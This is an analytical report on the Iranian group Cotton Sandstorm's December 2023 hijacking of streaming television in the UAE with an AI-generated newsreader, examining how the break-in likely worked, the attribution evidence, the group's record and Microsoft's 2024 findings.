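# Cotton Sandstorm's hijacking of streaming television with an AI-generated newsreader, December 2023

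## What did viewers see, and which services were hijacked?

On the night of 10 December 2023, hackers interrupted internet television in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and replaced viewers' programmes with a bulletin about the suffering of Palestinians, read by an AI-generated newsreader. A persona called "For Humanity" claimed the operation. A persona is an invented group that takes credit so that the state behind it can deny its part. Two months later, Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* (2024) attributed the hijacking to Cotton Sandstorm, the company's name for a hacking group tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

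The war in Gaza had begun two months earlier, on 7 October 2023, when the Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel and took about 240 hostages into Gaza. Israel responded with a military campaign there.

The hackers reached their audience through Internet Protocol television, or IPTV, which delivers channels over an internet connection instead of an aerial, cable or satellite dish. Hulu and YouTube TV are legal examples, according to Silent Push, a security company that has studied IPTV piracy. Pirate operators capture the feed of a licensed channel, restream it and charge a fraction of the usual price. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major IPTV Piracy Network Uncovered Spanning 1100 Domains* describes one pirate network that sometimes advertised thousands of channels for as little as $15 a month.

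Many subscribers watch through a set-top box, a small computer that plugs into the television and turns the stream into a picture. The box and the subscription often come from separate companies, and press coverage of the hijacking regularly confused the two.

An AI-generated anchor is a synthetic newsreader. Software produces the face, the voice or both, and whoever runs the software supplies the script.

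### The night of 10 December

Nearly everything publicly known about the viewers' experience comes from one report in a Dubai newspaper, Khaleej Times' *UAE* (2023). Its reporter spoke to two people who had been watching through a streaming box, the HK1 RBOX, and identified them only by their initials because the box was illegal.

AA, a Dubai resident, had BBC News on at around 10.30 pm when the programme broke off. AA remembered harrowing pictures from Palestine, then a frozen screen and a message in capitals on a green background, then the anchor. JF, a European woman, was watching a quiz show. She heard an odd whirring noise, then saw the message, and then a "bespectacled AI anchor" with a ticker of Palestinian dead and wounded. Her children were in the room. She said that "every channel we switched to displayed the same content."

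The two accounts differ slightly on the order of events, with only AA putting some of the footage before the message. A small difference like this is not surprising when startled people recall a few seconds of television.

The message, as Khaleej Times printed it, began "We have no choice but to hack" and said the purpose was to reach the viewer. The newspaper seems to have corrected the English. CyberScoop's *Microsoft*, a news story about the company's findings, has "We no choice (sic) to but to hack", and Dark Reading's *Hacktivists Interrupt UAE TV Streams With a Message About Gaza* (2023) puts "have" in square brackets, which also suggests that the word was missing from the screen. The anchor then opened with "For the sake of humanity" and, in CyberScoop's transcription, promised to tell viewers about some of Israel's "crimes against the Palestinian people".

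The length of the hijacking is hard to establish. Khaleej Times first published its story at 8.40 on Monday morning, about ten hours after AA's screen froze, and described the problem as unresolved. It kept that description when it updated the story at 8.48 that evening. "Unresolved" could mean that the bulletin was still playing, or only that the provider had not yet restored normal service.

Khaleej Times described a bulletin on Palestinian women and children in Israeli prisons, with pictures of them in distress. Microsoft described images purportedly showing Palestinians whom Israeli military operations had injured and killed. Both descriptions could be accurate, since one bulletin could have covered both subjects and the two drew on different material. The newspaper had viewers and their recordings, while Microsoft relied in part on videos that For Humanity had posted on the messaging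 app Telegram. The ticker JF saw fits Microsoft's version at least as well as the newspaper's. The web edition of Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* includes the text "Oct 8, 180 killed, 347 wounded" in its description of a still from the broadcast, so the casualty figures apparently came with dates.

Whether the pictures were genuine is a separate matter, and nobody seems to have settled it. Raw Story's *Iran-backed hackers interrupt UAE, UK and Canadian programming* and VOA's *Iranian Hackers Interrupt UAE Broadcasts With Deepfake News* both called the images unverified. That means only that no one had confirmed who was in them, or where and when someone took them. It is much weaker than calling them fabricated, yet the stronger word crept in. The entry in an international database of AI incidents, OECD's *Iranian Hackers Use AI Deepfakes to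 Spread Disinformation via UAE Streaming Services*, refers to "fabricated reports and unverified images". (The entry carries a label stating that AI wrote the summary.)

Microsoft wrote of a "fake news broadcast" but offered no finding that the pictures were fake, so the safest reading is that it meant the newsroom. There was some reason to suspect the pictures, because a week before the hijacking DW's *Fact check* (2023) had described AI-generated images as a disinformation tool in the same war. But real photographs of dead and injured people in Gaza were also plentiful by December 2023, and a propagandist had little need to invent them.

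### What the hackers broke into

Most of the Khaleej Times report suggests that the hackers broke into the provider's systems rather than subscribers' set-top boxes. The provider apologised to subscribers and acknowledged that its systems had been hacked. Obaidullah Kazmi, founder of the Dubai security company Credo, suggested that the intruders had compromised the streaming servers of an illicit IPTV network. However, the story opened by saying that the attack "targeted set-top boxes". Some took this literally, including the security company Bitdefender, which told its readers that hackers had compromised boxes across the UAE.

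Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners took a similar view of the box in Dark Reading: "I don't think this was the source of the problem." He allowed that it was possible, because cheap Android boxes get few security updates and often lose support within a couple of years. But he said a badly secured streaming provider "wouldn't be hard to compromise", and that pushing false content through one would not be hard either.

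JF's channel-hopping is the best clue to where the hijacking took place. Television hijackers of earlier decades typically jammed one station's signal, as Dark Reading pointed out, but this interruption affected many channels at once. The fault therefore had to lie at a point that all of them passed through, which could be either the box or the provider. Hijacking the boxes would have required control of a great many devices in separate homes. One intrusion at the provider would have had the same effect, and the provider had admitted to an intrusion. An attack through the boxes remains possible but seems unlikely.

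In outline, a pirate channel reaches a living room like this:

1. The operator captures the feed of a real channel, or obtains it from someone else who has.
2. The operator loads that feed onto its own streaming servers.
3. The subscriber's box works from a channel list, in which each entry leads to a stream on those servers.
4. When the viewer picks BBC News, the box plays whatever arrives from that entry.

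The BBC has no role after the first step, so a pirate's customers can see something else under its name even if the BBC's own systems are secure. Anyone who controls the operator's servers can put one video behind every entry in the channel list, so that changing channel brings up the same video, as JF described. The subscriber's country makes no difference as long as the box connects to the same operator. One website in the pirate network that Infosecurity Magazine covered claimed to run 2,000 servers in 198 countries. No one has connected that network to the December hijacking, but it suggests how widely a single illegal operation can spread.

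Nicolas Arpagian of the cybersecurity firm HeadMind Partners made the same distinction in Raw Story, saying that the attackers targeted the operators that carry the channels, not the channels themselves. Fabrice Popineau, who researches AI at the French engineering school CentraleSupélec, told the same outlet that the real achievement was getting the bulletin into the right place, but Munro thought that was fairly easy. Neither appears from their remarks to have examined the breached systems, and Munro's view seems better grounded if the provider was a pirate with little money or motive to spend on security.

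The experts also disagreed about the danger to viewers. Kazmi warned that the weakness might extend to subscribers' home networks. Munro doubted it, because an intruder would have to get from the streaming service into the box and then into the home network, and would still need to break into the router to achieve much.

### Whose services were they?

Headlines placed the breached companies in the UAE. VOA wrote of streaming services "in the United Arab Emirates", and the OECD entry has "UAE Streaming Services" in its title. At least part of the audience was certainly in the UAE, but it is less clear that the companies were based there.

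According to Microsoft, videos that For Humanity posted on Telegram showed the group hacking into three online streaming services and disrupting several news channels. Microsoft did not name the services. The number comes from the hackers' own publicity, and the same report describes many Iranian personas that exaggerated what they had done, so it is best treated as For Humanity's claim.

In October 2024, the FBI, the US Treasury and Israel's National Cyber Directorate published better evidence on one victim. Their joint advisory, *New Tradecraft of Iranian Cyber Group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan aka Emennet Pasargad* (2024), says that the For Humanity operation "impacted" a US-based IPTV streaming company. It also says that the hackers used unauthorised access to IPTV "streaming services", in the plural, but it names no company.

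Published accounts variously describe the victims as an illegal set-top box service with customers in Dubai, three unnamed streaming services, and an American IPTV company. These descriptions may overlap. The American company could be one of the three services, and it could have supplied the streams that the set-top box service resold, but no published account connects them. The evidence shows only that the hackers hijacked streaming services with viewers in the UAE.

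Antoniuk (2023), in *TV service in UAE hacked to show alleged atrocities in Palestine*, thought the UAE a likely target because its leaders had recently announced plans to keep diplomatic ties with Israel while calling for an end to the violence. That is a sensible guess, but if the hackers broke into a provider with customers in several countries, Emirati viewers would have seen the bulletin whether or not the UAE was singled out.

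### How far did it reach?

Microsoft's blog post *Iran accelerates cyber ops against Israel from chaotic start* (2024) states as fact that the disruption "reached audiences in the UAE, UK, and Canada". In the full report that the post accompanied, Microsoft wrote only that news outlets and viewers in the three countries had reported disruptions, including to the BBC, that "matched For Humanity's claims".

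Endnotes 14 and 15 support this passage. Note 14, on the broadcast itself, lists the Khaleej Times story, a page from a site called The Emirates Times, a YouTube video and a TikTok video. Note 15, on the reports from the three countries, lists an archived copy of the same Khaleej Times story and the same two videos. The newspaper covered residents of the UAE and did not mention Britain or Canada, and note 15 cites no British or Canadian news outlet. The public evidence for those two countries is therefore one YouTube video and one TikTok video. Microsoft did not explain what either video shows or where its maker was.

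Later coverage by CyberScoop, Raw Story and VOA adds no independent support, because they all took the three countries from Microsoft. Raw Story also exaggerated the claim slightly, saying that the hackers interrupted "BBC and a host of other European TV streaming services", which implies that they broke into the BBC.

It is still reasonable to believe that some people in Britain and Canada saw the bulletin, because pirate IPTV crosses borders easily, an American company was among the victims, and Microsoft may hold unpublished evidence. But the disruption there was probably smaller than the phrase "reached audiences" suggests.

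No published figure for the size of the audience has turned up for any country. Khaleej Times wrote of "many" residents and quoted two. Antoniuk noted at the time that it was unclear how many people had seen the footage. Even a rough estimate for the UAE would need the number of illegal boxes in use, which Khaleej Times also called unclear. The newspaper included a report that licensed retailers might be losing up to 40 per cent of their business to illegal decoders and satellite dishes. That suggests a large pirate market, but it does not show how many people had this service switched on at half past ten on a Sunday night.

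### Was it a deepfake?

VOA and the OECD entry both used the word "deepfake". Strictly, a deepfake imitates a real person to make viewers believe that person said or did something they never did. The end of VOA's story mentions deepfakes in this strict sense, which impersonated real news anchors, including some of VOA's.

No source has identified a real presenter behind the bespectacled anchor of 10 December. Microsoft called the figure "apparently AI-generated", and the FBI and its partners wrote of "an AI-generated news anchor". Either phrase is more accurate than "deepfake". The hackers had also identified themselves as hackers on screen before the anchor spoke, and both viewers in the newspaper described seeing an AI anchor. "Deepfake" would be accurate if someone showed that the software had copied a real newsreader's face or voice.

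## Who carried it out, and how strong is the evidence?

In December 2023 nobody had publicly identified the hackers, who called themselves For Humanity. Dark Reading called them "hacktivists" (people who hack for a political cause) in a headline that month, which is the impression a state wants to give when it hides behind a persona.

Microsoft attributed the hijacking to Cotton Sandstorm in February 2024, and the US and Israeli governments did so more firmly in October. None of them has published evidence linking the group to this particular hijacking, so outsiders have almost nothing to check. The attribution is probably right, but the case for it depends mostly on the accusers' reliability and the group's past behaviour.

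### Microsoft's judgement, February 2024

Microsoft prefaced its finding with "We assess", which in intelligence writing marks a judgement rather than a direct observation. Analysts often add whether their confidence is low, moderate or high, but Microsoft did not. Two pages later, it wrote without this qualifier that Cotton Sandstorm "ran multiple influence operations" in December, one of them as For Humanity. In the blog post accompanying the report, Microsoft blamed "Iran" and did not mention Cotton Sandstorm.

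Elsewhere in the report, the analysts linked one set of fake social media accounts to Cotton Sandstorm only "with low confidence". They also conceded that they lacked strong forensic evidence on a different persona, Cyber Toufan Al-Aksa, and that an Iranian partner abroad might be running it. They attached no such caveat to For Humanity, so they presumably thought that link was firmer, but a missing caveat is weak evidence.

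The published evidence doesn't show who was running the For Humanity persona. Microsoft cited the press reports and video clips already described, along with For Humanity's own Telegram channel, but these show only that the hijacking happened and that the persona claimed it. To identify who was behind the persona, an outsider would want evidence such as a server that Cotton Sandstorm had used before or an account registered from Iran. Microsoft may well have such evidence, but security companies often withhold it because publishing it would show the hackers what to change.

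### The joint advisory, October 2024

The FBI and its partners stated as fact that Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan (ASA), the company name the group was then using, "was also responsible" for the For Humanity operation. Elsewhere in the same document they used "assess", for example when they linked the group to a persona called Cyber Court. They therefore probably chose the firmer wording on the hijacking deliberately, although a document with three official authors may not be perfectly consistent.

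The agencies said the advisory as a whole was based on FBI investigations, technical analysis of the group's intrusions, and contacts with "numerous entities" that the group had affected, but they did not give the basis for individual findings. They did not explain how the hackers got into the streaming services or how investigators traced the break-in to Iran.

The agencies published a list of internet addresses and domains that the group had used, with dates. The group was using three of the address ranges and one of the domains in December 2023, but the agencies did not tie any of them to the hijacking. A breached streaming company that had kept its logs could search them for those addresses. No company has published the results of such a search.

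The advisory seems to support Microsoft's finding with the FBI's own information. The bureau knew of an American victim that Microsoft had not mentioned, and a hacked American company is the kind of victim it would have interviewed. The advisory also credits Microsoft for a different finding, that the group had been scouting election-related websites in 2024, but does not credit Microsoft for the account of the hijacking.

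The advisory is best treated as partial confirmation, because the investigation behind it probably overlapped with Microsoft's. The advisory does not credit Microsoft, but that does not prove the investigation was independent. Microsoft's conclusion had been public for almost nine months, and Microsoft and the FBI may have shared information privately. The agencies also called the operation "well-known" for its AI-generated anchor, which suggests that they had read the public coverage. Although three agencies signed the advisory, it attributes the underlying work to the FBI alone.

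### Can the accusers be trusted?

Microsoft, Israel and the United States all had something to gain. Microsoft sells security products, and its reports on attacks like this one advertise how much it can detect. Israel was at war with Hamas, which Iran supports, and the United States had been pursuing this group since 2020.

Still, Microsoft published findings that a company that only wanted to inflate the Iranian threat would have left out. It had seen no clear evidence that Iranian hackers coordinated with Hamas before the 7 October attack, and it showed that several Iranian claims of successful cyberattacks were exaggerated or false.

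The French government's cyber agencies have also backed at least one of Microsoft's earlier attributions. In early 2023 Microsoft blamed an attack on the French satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo on an Iranian state group that it then called Neptunium. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) reached the same conclusion, citing technical traces of the attackers' infrastructure. France was not neutral by then. It had expelled two Iranian embassy staff that August after an attack on French embassy employees in Iran, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Expulsion of two employees of the Iranian Embassy in France* (2026). But the CERT-FR report is more specific about its evidence than either accusation over the television hijacking.

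No Iranian response to the hijacking accusation is known. Iran "routinely denies" malicious hacking, according to Satter and Stargardter's *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks* (2026), and its mission to the United Nations did not answer their questions about the French accusations. Iranian officials also rejected "baseless accusations" about the 2020 US election, according to Anchorage Daily News' *US indicts two Iranian hackers over 2020 election misinformation campaign* (2021). A denial of the hijacking would have been little evidence either way, since Iran could be expected to issue one whether or not it was responsible.

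Nobody seems to have published a rival theory. The obvious one is that For Humanity was a group of pro-Palestinian volunteers, as it appeared to be. If a pirate streaming provider is as easy to break into as Ken Munro of Pen Test Partners thought, plenty of people could have carried out the hijacking. Technical skill then does little to narrow the list of suspects, and the group's habits matter more.

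### The group and its names

Cotton Sandstorm has unusually many names because it works through companies that keep changing theirs, and because each government and security firm gives it its own label.

| Name | What it refers to |
| --- | --- |
| Net Peygard Samavat, Eeleyanet Gostar, Emennet Pasargad, Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan | Company names the group has used in Iran |
| Shahid Shushtari (or Shoostari) | The unit of the IRGC, as the US and French governments now call it |
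| Cotton Sandstorm, earlier Neptunium | Microsoft's names |
| UNC5866 | Google's name |
| Haywire Kitten, Marnanbridge | Other names in use among security companies |
| For Humanity, Cyber Court, Anzu Team | Some of its personas |

The unit belongs to the IRGC's Cyber-Electronic Command, which the US Treasury sanctioned in 2018. The command works through "a series of front companies", according to a 2024 Treasury statement in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Cyberattacks*. The Treasury said the companies' managers and key staff know they are working for the command, but much of the Iranian public does not.

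Emennet Pasargad fits that description. It presented itself as a cybersecurity business and had Iranian government clients, including the Guardian Council, which vets election candidates. The FBI learned in mid-2024 that the group was using its newer name, Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan, as cover in areas such as personnel and finance.

The group has also set up front companies to hide its servers. Hackers usually rent servers from a reseller, a firm that buys space in bulk from a larger host. According to the FBI, the group ran its own reseller, Server-Speed, from about April 2023 and switched to another, VPS-Agent, in May 2024. Both bought space from European providers and passed it to the group's hackers, so anyone tracing an attack would find what looked like an ordinary hosting business. Server-Speed was operating in December 2023, but the FBI did not say whether the hackers used it against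 the streaming services.

### A precedent from 2020

The closest parallel to the hijacking comes from the 2020 US presidential election. In November 2021, American prosecutors charged two contractors for Emennet Pasargad, Seyyed Mohammad Hosein Musa Kazemi and Sajjad Kashian (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Iranian Nationals Charged for Cyber-Enabled Disinformation and Threat Campaign*).

According to the indictment, the conspirators:

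- downloaded information on more than 100,000 voters from one state's badly configured computer system;
- sent threatening emails to tens of thousands of registered voters while posing as the Proud Boys, an American far-right group;
- circulated a video that pretended to show someone hacking voter websites to produce fraudulent ballots;
- broke into the network of an American media company in September and October.

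On 4 November, the day after the vote, they used stolen passwords to try to get back into the media company's network. Prosecutors said this access would have let them spread false claims about the election through content they had altered or created. The attempt failed because the FBI had already warned the company, which had shut them out.

If the allegation is true, people working for this group tried to publish false news through someone else's media outlet three years before the hijacking. No court has tried the allegation, because both men are believed to be in Iran. The log-in failed, so prosecutors had to infer what the hackers meant to do next. The U.S. Department of Justice did not say whether the company was a broadcaster.

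On the same day as the charges, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Emennet Pasargad, both defendants and four of the company's leaders. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information on the two men.

### Charlie Hebdo, Sweden and the Olympics

On 4 January 2023, the day Charlie Hebdo was due to publish cartoons of Iran's supreme leader, the magazine's publisher found that hackers had defaced its online shop and stolen the shop's customer database. CERT-FR confirmed that the group had targeted the magazine in 2020, after it reprinted cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad.

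In Sweden, the group sent mass text messages to stir up Muslim protests after extremists burned copies of the Quran, according to FDD's *U.S. and Israel Expose Iran’s Tenacious Malign Influence* (2024), a brief from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran. The group used the persona Anzu Team. Swedish prosecutors and the Swedish security service issued public statements on the case in September 2024.

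The Paris Olympics operation looks most like the television hijacking, since in both cases hackers broke into a supplier. From 20 July 2024, hackers were inside a French company that manages video display screens, and any of its clients could have been affected. They tried to show photomontages attacking the presence of Israeli athletes, but the company discovered the intrusion before the pictures reached a screen. The FBI expected the group to keep looking for targets of this kind, which give it many victims for little effort.

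CERT-FR published several pieces of evidence for the Olympics case. The attackers used two internet addresses belonging to Iranian providers while in the company's network. Their photomontages had appeared on a Persian-language Instagram account the day before the intrusion came to light. Several of their tools matched ones that security companies and foreign governments had already associated with Emennet Pasargad, although this evidence depends on those earlier attributions being correct. Nobody has published comparable evidence for the hijacking of December 2023, and the French report, which deals with attacks on France, does not mention it.

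Cotton Sandstorm's record makes the attribution considerably more believable. The Iranian unit had a history of inventing activists and trying to use other people's media, so it is a much more likely suspect than an unknown band of volunteers that appeared in December 2023. Another Iranian unit could have used the same methods, however, so the similarities would not identify the group without the judgements of Microsoft and the FBI.

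### The group in 2025 and 2026

About a year after the joint advisory, the United States offered up to $10 million for information on the group and named two more people. SecurityWeek's *US Posts $10 Million Bounty for Iranian Hackers* identifies them as Mohammad Bagher Shirinkar, the alleged leader of Shahid Shushtari, and Fatemeh Sedighian Kashi, a long-time employee who allegedly helps plan its operations. The offer seems to have brought no new evidence about the hijacking.

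Sanctions and exposure had not visibly slowed the group by then. Josh Atkins of Google's threat intelligence team said in CyberScoop's *Officials offer $10M reward for information on IRGC-linked leader and close associate* that the group had been sending deceptive emails and delivering malware "at a fairly consistent pace since 2020".

Much less is known about what Cotton Sandstorm has done since the United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran's hacking groups played no meaningful part in the first days, according to analysts in Bloomberg's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026). In the early hours of the war, hackers took over Iranian television stations.

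There are two weak signs of later activity. Tenable's *Operation Epic Fury*, a security company's briefing on the war, lists a "revived Altoufan Team" among the groups linked to Iran. Microsoft had identified Al-Toufan as a Cotton Sandstorm persona in 2024, so this could be the same people, but anyone can reuse a name. *Iran's cyber war machine is accelerating and the ceasefire doesn't cover it*, from the security company Anomali, includes a timeline that lists UNC5866 as using a wiper, malware that destroys data, against Israeli targets in April. That would go beyond propaganda, but one line in a vendor's timeline is weak evidence.

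CERT-FR attributes the best-documented Iranian cyberattack of the war to a sister unit, Shahid Kaveh. In October 2026 the attackers tampered with refrigeration controls at about 700 French sites, mostly supermarkets, and at least 15 fires broke out. Martin (2026) reported in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that the Paris prosecutor has opened an investigation into the unit's leaders. The latest attack that the French government has attributed to Shahid Shushtari is still the 2024 Olympics operation.

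## What does Microsoft's February 2024 report say about the operation?

Microsoft's 17-page report contains only four sentences about the hijacking, three on page 10 beside a still from the broadcast and one on page 12. The rest covers Iran's wider campaign during the first months of the war in Gaza. That material is more useful because it helps to explain what the hackers wanted from a television audience.

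The report is dated 7 February 2024 and credited to Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the company's security research arm, with no individual authors named. It covers 7 October to the end of 2023, plus some trends from the previous spring. The accompanying blog post, dated a day earlier, is by Clint Watts, general manager of the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, which studies influence operations by foreign states.

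Microsoft's post and its report describe the AI newsreader slightly differently. In the post, Watts called the hijacking the "first Iranian influence operation Microsoft has detected" in which AI was a "key component" of the messaging. The report also describes AI as a key component, but lists it among "new techniques we've not seen from Iranian actors" and does not use the word "first". The two statements are close in meaning, and both cover only what Microsoft had seen.

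Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft wrote that Cotton Sandstorm and others had been using AI-generated images and videos since the war began. One probable example was a picture of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, on banners that Iranian operatives had reportedly tricked Israelis into hanging in their neighbourhoods. Microsoft's claim of a "first" therefore depends on the term "key component", which it did not define. The Israeli analyst Danny Citrinowicz omitted this qualification in INSS's *The Report That Exposes*, writing that Iran's activity had relied on AI tools "for the first time".

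### Three phases

Microsoft divided the campaign into three phases. In the first, just after the Hamas attack, Iranian groups mostly improvised, relying on access they already had, recycling old material and making false claims. On 8 October, for instance, a persona called Cyber Avengers claimed to leak documents from an Israeli power plant, but another Iranian persona had published the same documents in June 2022.

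From mid-October more groups joined in, and some began destroying data. Microsoft tracked nine Iranian groups active against Israel in the first week of the war and 14 by day 15. (CyberScoop gives 15 groups, perhaps through confusion with the day.)

The third phase began in late November, when Iranian groups started targeting countries that Iran believed were helping Israel. They attacked Bahrain and Albania and took an Israeli-made industrial controller offline at a water authority in Pennsylvania. At about the same time, the Houthis, an Iran-backed militant group in Yemen, began attacking ships linked to Israel. The television hijacking of 10 December was part of this phase.

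Microsoft also counted Iranian groups' cyber-enabled influence operations, its term for operations that combine hacking with messaging and the deceptive amplification of that messaging. The rate rose from roughly one every other month in 2021 to 11 in October 2023, ten of them against Israel. The previous monthly record was six, in November 2022. Microsoft's *Rinse and repeat* (2023) had put the total for all of 2022 at 24, so the October 2023 count was almost half that year's total.

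These figures measure how often Iranian groups attempted operations, not what those operations achieved. Microsoft described the earliest operations of the war as hastily implemented. It also left out several groups that it suspected of working for Iran but could not link to the country with enough confidence.

By February the groups had slowed down, which Microsoft thought gave them time to gain better access or prepare more elaborate operations. The hijacking seems to have resulted from that slower pace, since the hackers had to get into the streaming services and have a finished bulletin ready to broadcast.

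### Cotton Sandstorm's other operations

Microsoft called Cotton Sandstorm Iran's most prolific influence operator. The group launched three operations on 21 October, in the third week of the war. Microsoft and the FBI have between them described the following operations from the last three months of 2023:

| Date | Name used | What the group did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 7 October | Contact-HSTG | Tried to contact the families of Israeli hostages, posing as Hamas's military wing |
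| 21 October | Not given | Shared a video of hackers defacing digital displays at synagogues with messages about "genocide" in Gaza |
| October | Cyber Flood | Sent Israelis mass texts and emails that publicised claimed hacks or falsely warned of Hamas attacks on a nuclear site |
| 21 November | Al-Toufan | Targeted Bahraini government and financial organisations |
| December | For Palestinians | Called on the international community to condemn Israel's attacks on Gaza |
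| December | For Humanity | Made the same appeal and hijacked streaming television |

The synagogue displays are the most similar earlier case to the hijacking. In both, the hackers put their message on other people's screens, so they did not need anyone to visit a website or follow an account. Microsoft similarly argued, in discussing the group's mass texts, that a message on someone's phone has more effect than posts from fake social media accounts.

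Messages sent directly to people could still be caught by spam filters. Google's *Tool of First Resort* (2024), a report on hacking during the same war, reports that the group sent Cyber Flood's emails from the hijacked accounts of Israeli local governments. The emails were meant for thousands of people, but Gmail automatically marked them as spam for its users.

### What was the hijacking for?

Microsoft identified four aims behind Iran's operations:

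- destabilising Israel by deepening its political divisions, often by posing as Israeli activists who wanted Netanyahu removed;
- retaliating, as when Cyber Avengers claimed attacks on Israeli electricity, water and fuel after Israel announced that it would cut off those supplies to Gaza;
- intimidating Israelis, including soldiers and their families;
- weakening international support for Israel.

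Microsoft listed the For Humanity and For Palestinians operations under international support. That fits the broadcast, which showed people outside Israel a bulletin about Palestinian suffering. The report's sentence on the two operations cites only a post on For Humanity's Telegram channel. Microsoft published nothing about how For Palestinians worked or whether anyone noticed it.

### Why the UAE?

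Microsoft did not explain why the bulletin appeared in the UAE. Antoniuk suggested a political reason at the time, that the country's leaders planned to keep their diplomatic ties with Israel. The timing fits, because Iranian groups were then starting to target Israel's partners. Less than three weeks earlier, Cotton Sandstorm had targeted Bahrain, which, like the UAE, had established relations with Israel in 2020.

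The hackers may simply have been looking for any streaming service they could break into, and found one with customers in the UAE. Security experts in Khaleej Times and Dark Reading pointed out that unlicensed services tend to be easy targets. One victim was American, and Microsoft reported disruption in the UAE "and elsewhere". If people in Britain and Canada saw the bulletin too, an explanation based on Emirati foreign policy accounts for only part of the audience.

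Watts did not treat the UAE as a target in its own right. He listed Albania, Bahrain and the United States as the countries to which Iran had extended its attacks. CyberScoop, not Watts, added the UAE to that list. The published fragments of the bulletin contain no criticism of the Emirati government, which would be strange if the hackers meant to punish it.

Microsoft's figures for Iranian hacking by country are less help than they first appear:

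| Country | Share in the 75 days before the war | Share in the first 75 days of the war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel | 23% | 43% |
| United Arab Emirates | 10% | 6% |
| United States | 9% | 10% |

The second period includes the night of the hijacking. The UAE's share fell, but that could simply reflect the surge against Israel. With Israel excluded from both periods, the UAE's share still fell, from about 13 per cent to 11 per cent, while the American share rose from about 12 per cent to 18 per cent. The war does not seem to have made Iranian hackers more interested in the UAE relative to other countries.

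This counts only slightly against the political explanation. The figures cover Iranian state hacking in general, and one hijacking would barely change them. Bahrain and Albania are not among the 14 countries Microsoft listed for the war period, although its analysts described Iranian operations against both. The pre-war figure could even support the political explanation, since the UAE was already Iran's second most frequent target.

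Opportunity probably explains the choice of streaming services better than the UAE's ties to Israel do, but both could have played a part. Hackers who wanted to turn foreign audiences against Israel could have picked a provider because its security was weak and still been glad that many of its customers lived in the UAE.

### How much did Iran's campaign achieve?

Microsoft was sceptical about much of what Iranian groups claimed. One persona, Soldiers of Solomon, said it had ransomed the security cameras at Nevatim, an Israeli air base, but the footage came from a town north of Tel Aviv that has a street called Nevatim. In the same month, Google similarly called recent claims by pro-Iran groups "largely exaggerated and misleading". It judged that the hackers wanted to make Israel look weak at least as much as to cause physical damage.

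The hijacking is better supported than most of these claims because both viewers and the provider confirmed it, although For Humanity could still have exaggerated its scale.

Microsoft also thought that Iran's influence work had been more agile and effective early in the war, when it did not depend on hacking. Its main example was Tears of War, the fake Israeli protest movement behind the Netanyahu banners. An Iranian group launched the movement within days of the Hamas attack. A campaign like this can start quickly because it doesn't require hacking first.

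Iran's openly state-linked news sites also gained readers. Their share of internet traffic rose by 42 per cent in the first week of the war and was still 28 to 29 per cent above its earlier level a month later. The rise was especially strong in the United States and its English-speaking allies.

Microsoft's comparison of influence work with and without hacking is more a judgement than a measurement, because the company published no common metric for the two. A rise in traffic doesn't show that a site persuaded its visitors, and the start of a war also drives people to news of every kind. Still, the finding makes it harder to assume that a spectacular hack achieves more than an ordinary propaganda campaign.

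Watts was not entirely consistent about Iran's success. He wrote that Iran had "achieved growing success" after a chaotic start, although his colleagues had found its influence work most effective in the first days. He also suggested that Iran cared about "the appearance of having influence on the global stage" at least partly for its own sake. The hijacking fits that description, since the hackers posted videos of it on Telegram, where people who had never used the streaming services could watch it.

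### The warning about the 2024 US election

Both documents end with a look at future Iranian operations. Microsoft's analysts warned that Iranian groups were working together more, which would make the November 2024 US election harder to defend. Watts suggested that Iran might build on its 2020 operations, in which its operatives impersonated American extremists and incited violence against officials. He did not name the group responsible, but Microsoft attributes those operations to Cotton Sandstorm.

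Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), released in October, two weeks before the vote, reported that the group had scouted election-related websites in some swing states in April and done limited probing. In May it had scouted major American media outlets. Microsoft had not yet seen the group launch an influence operation aimed at the election, but expected one "imminently". Over the previous year the group had run batches of operations every three to ten weeks. Its last known operation, in late July, was against Israel's participation in the Paris Olympics.

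No one has reported that the expected operation took place. In December 2024, FDD's *America Resilient in the Face of Aggressive Foreign Malign Influence* noted the scouting but found no public reporting of a successful operation by the group.

A different IRGC-linked group, known as APT-42 or Mint Sandstorm, carried out the most serious Iranian attack on the election. It stole documents from Donald Trump's campaign and offered them to people connected with Joe Biden's campaign and then to news organisations. Mainstream outlets declined to publish them, but a Democratic operative and an independent journalist posted some of them online. Other Iranian operatives ran fake American news sites or posed as Americans urging a boycott of the vote. NPR's *Foreign influence efforts reached a fever pitch during the 2024 elections* (2024) found no indication that foreign efforts had swayed the results.

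Iran's mission to the United Nations denied any "motive nor intent" to interfere, according to Iran International, a Persian-language news outlet based in London.

Microsoft's general forecast was good, because Iran targeted the election through several groups. Its more specific expectation about Cotton Sandstorm seems to have been wrong, unless the group ran an operation that nobody has made public.

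It is not clear why the group held back, if it did. American authorities may have disrupted its plans. By 30 October, six days before the vote, they had seized the domains of the group's server business, VPS-Agent, and its persona Cyber Court. But the group had overcome earlier obstacles by changing names and suppliers, and no official has said that the seizures stopped an election operation.

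## What did the AI add, and how has Iran's use of it changed since?

On the public evidence, the hackers used AI to create the newsreader and reached their audience through the break-in. They would have reached the same screens with a human presenter, or with captions and no presenter.

### What AI did in each part of the operation

The hackers needed access to the streaming services, footage, a presenter and publicity.

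Nobody has reported any use of AI in the break-in. The FBI described the group's usual ways of getting into networks, which are conventional. The group guesses passwords automatically and uses widely available programs such as Masscan, which scans the internet for exposed machines, and SQLMap, which exploits a common flaw in website databases. The FBI did not say which of these, if any, the group used against the streaming services.

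AI could have produced some of the footage, but nobody has established whether it was genuine. The group was collecting real images at the time, and within hours of the Hamas attack it was searching for internet-connected cameras, mainly in Israel but also in Gaza. Nothing links those cameras to the bulletin, and ordinary news footage would have been easier to get.

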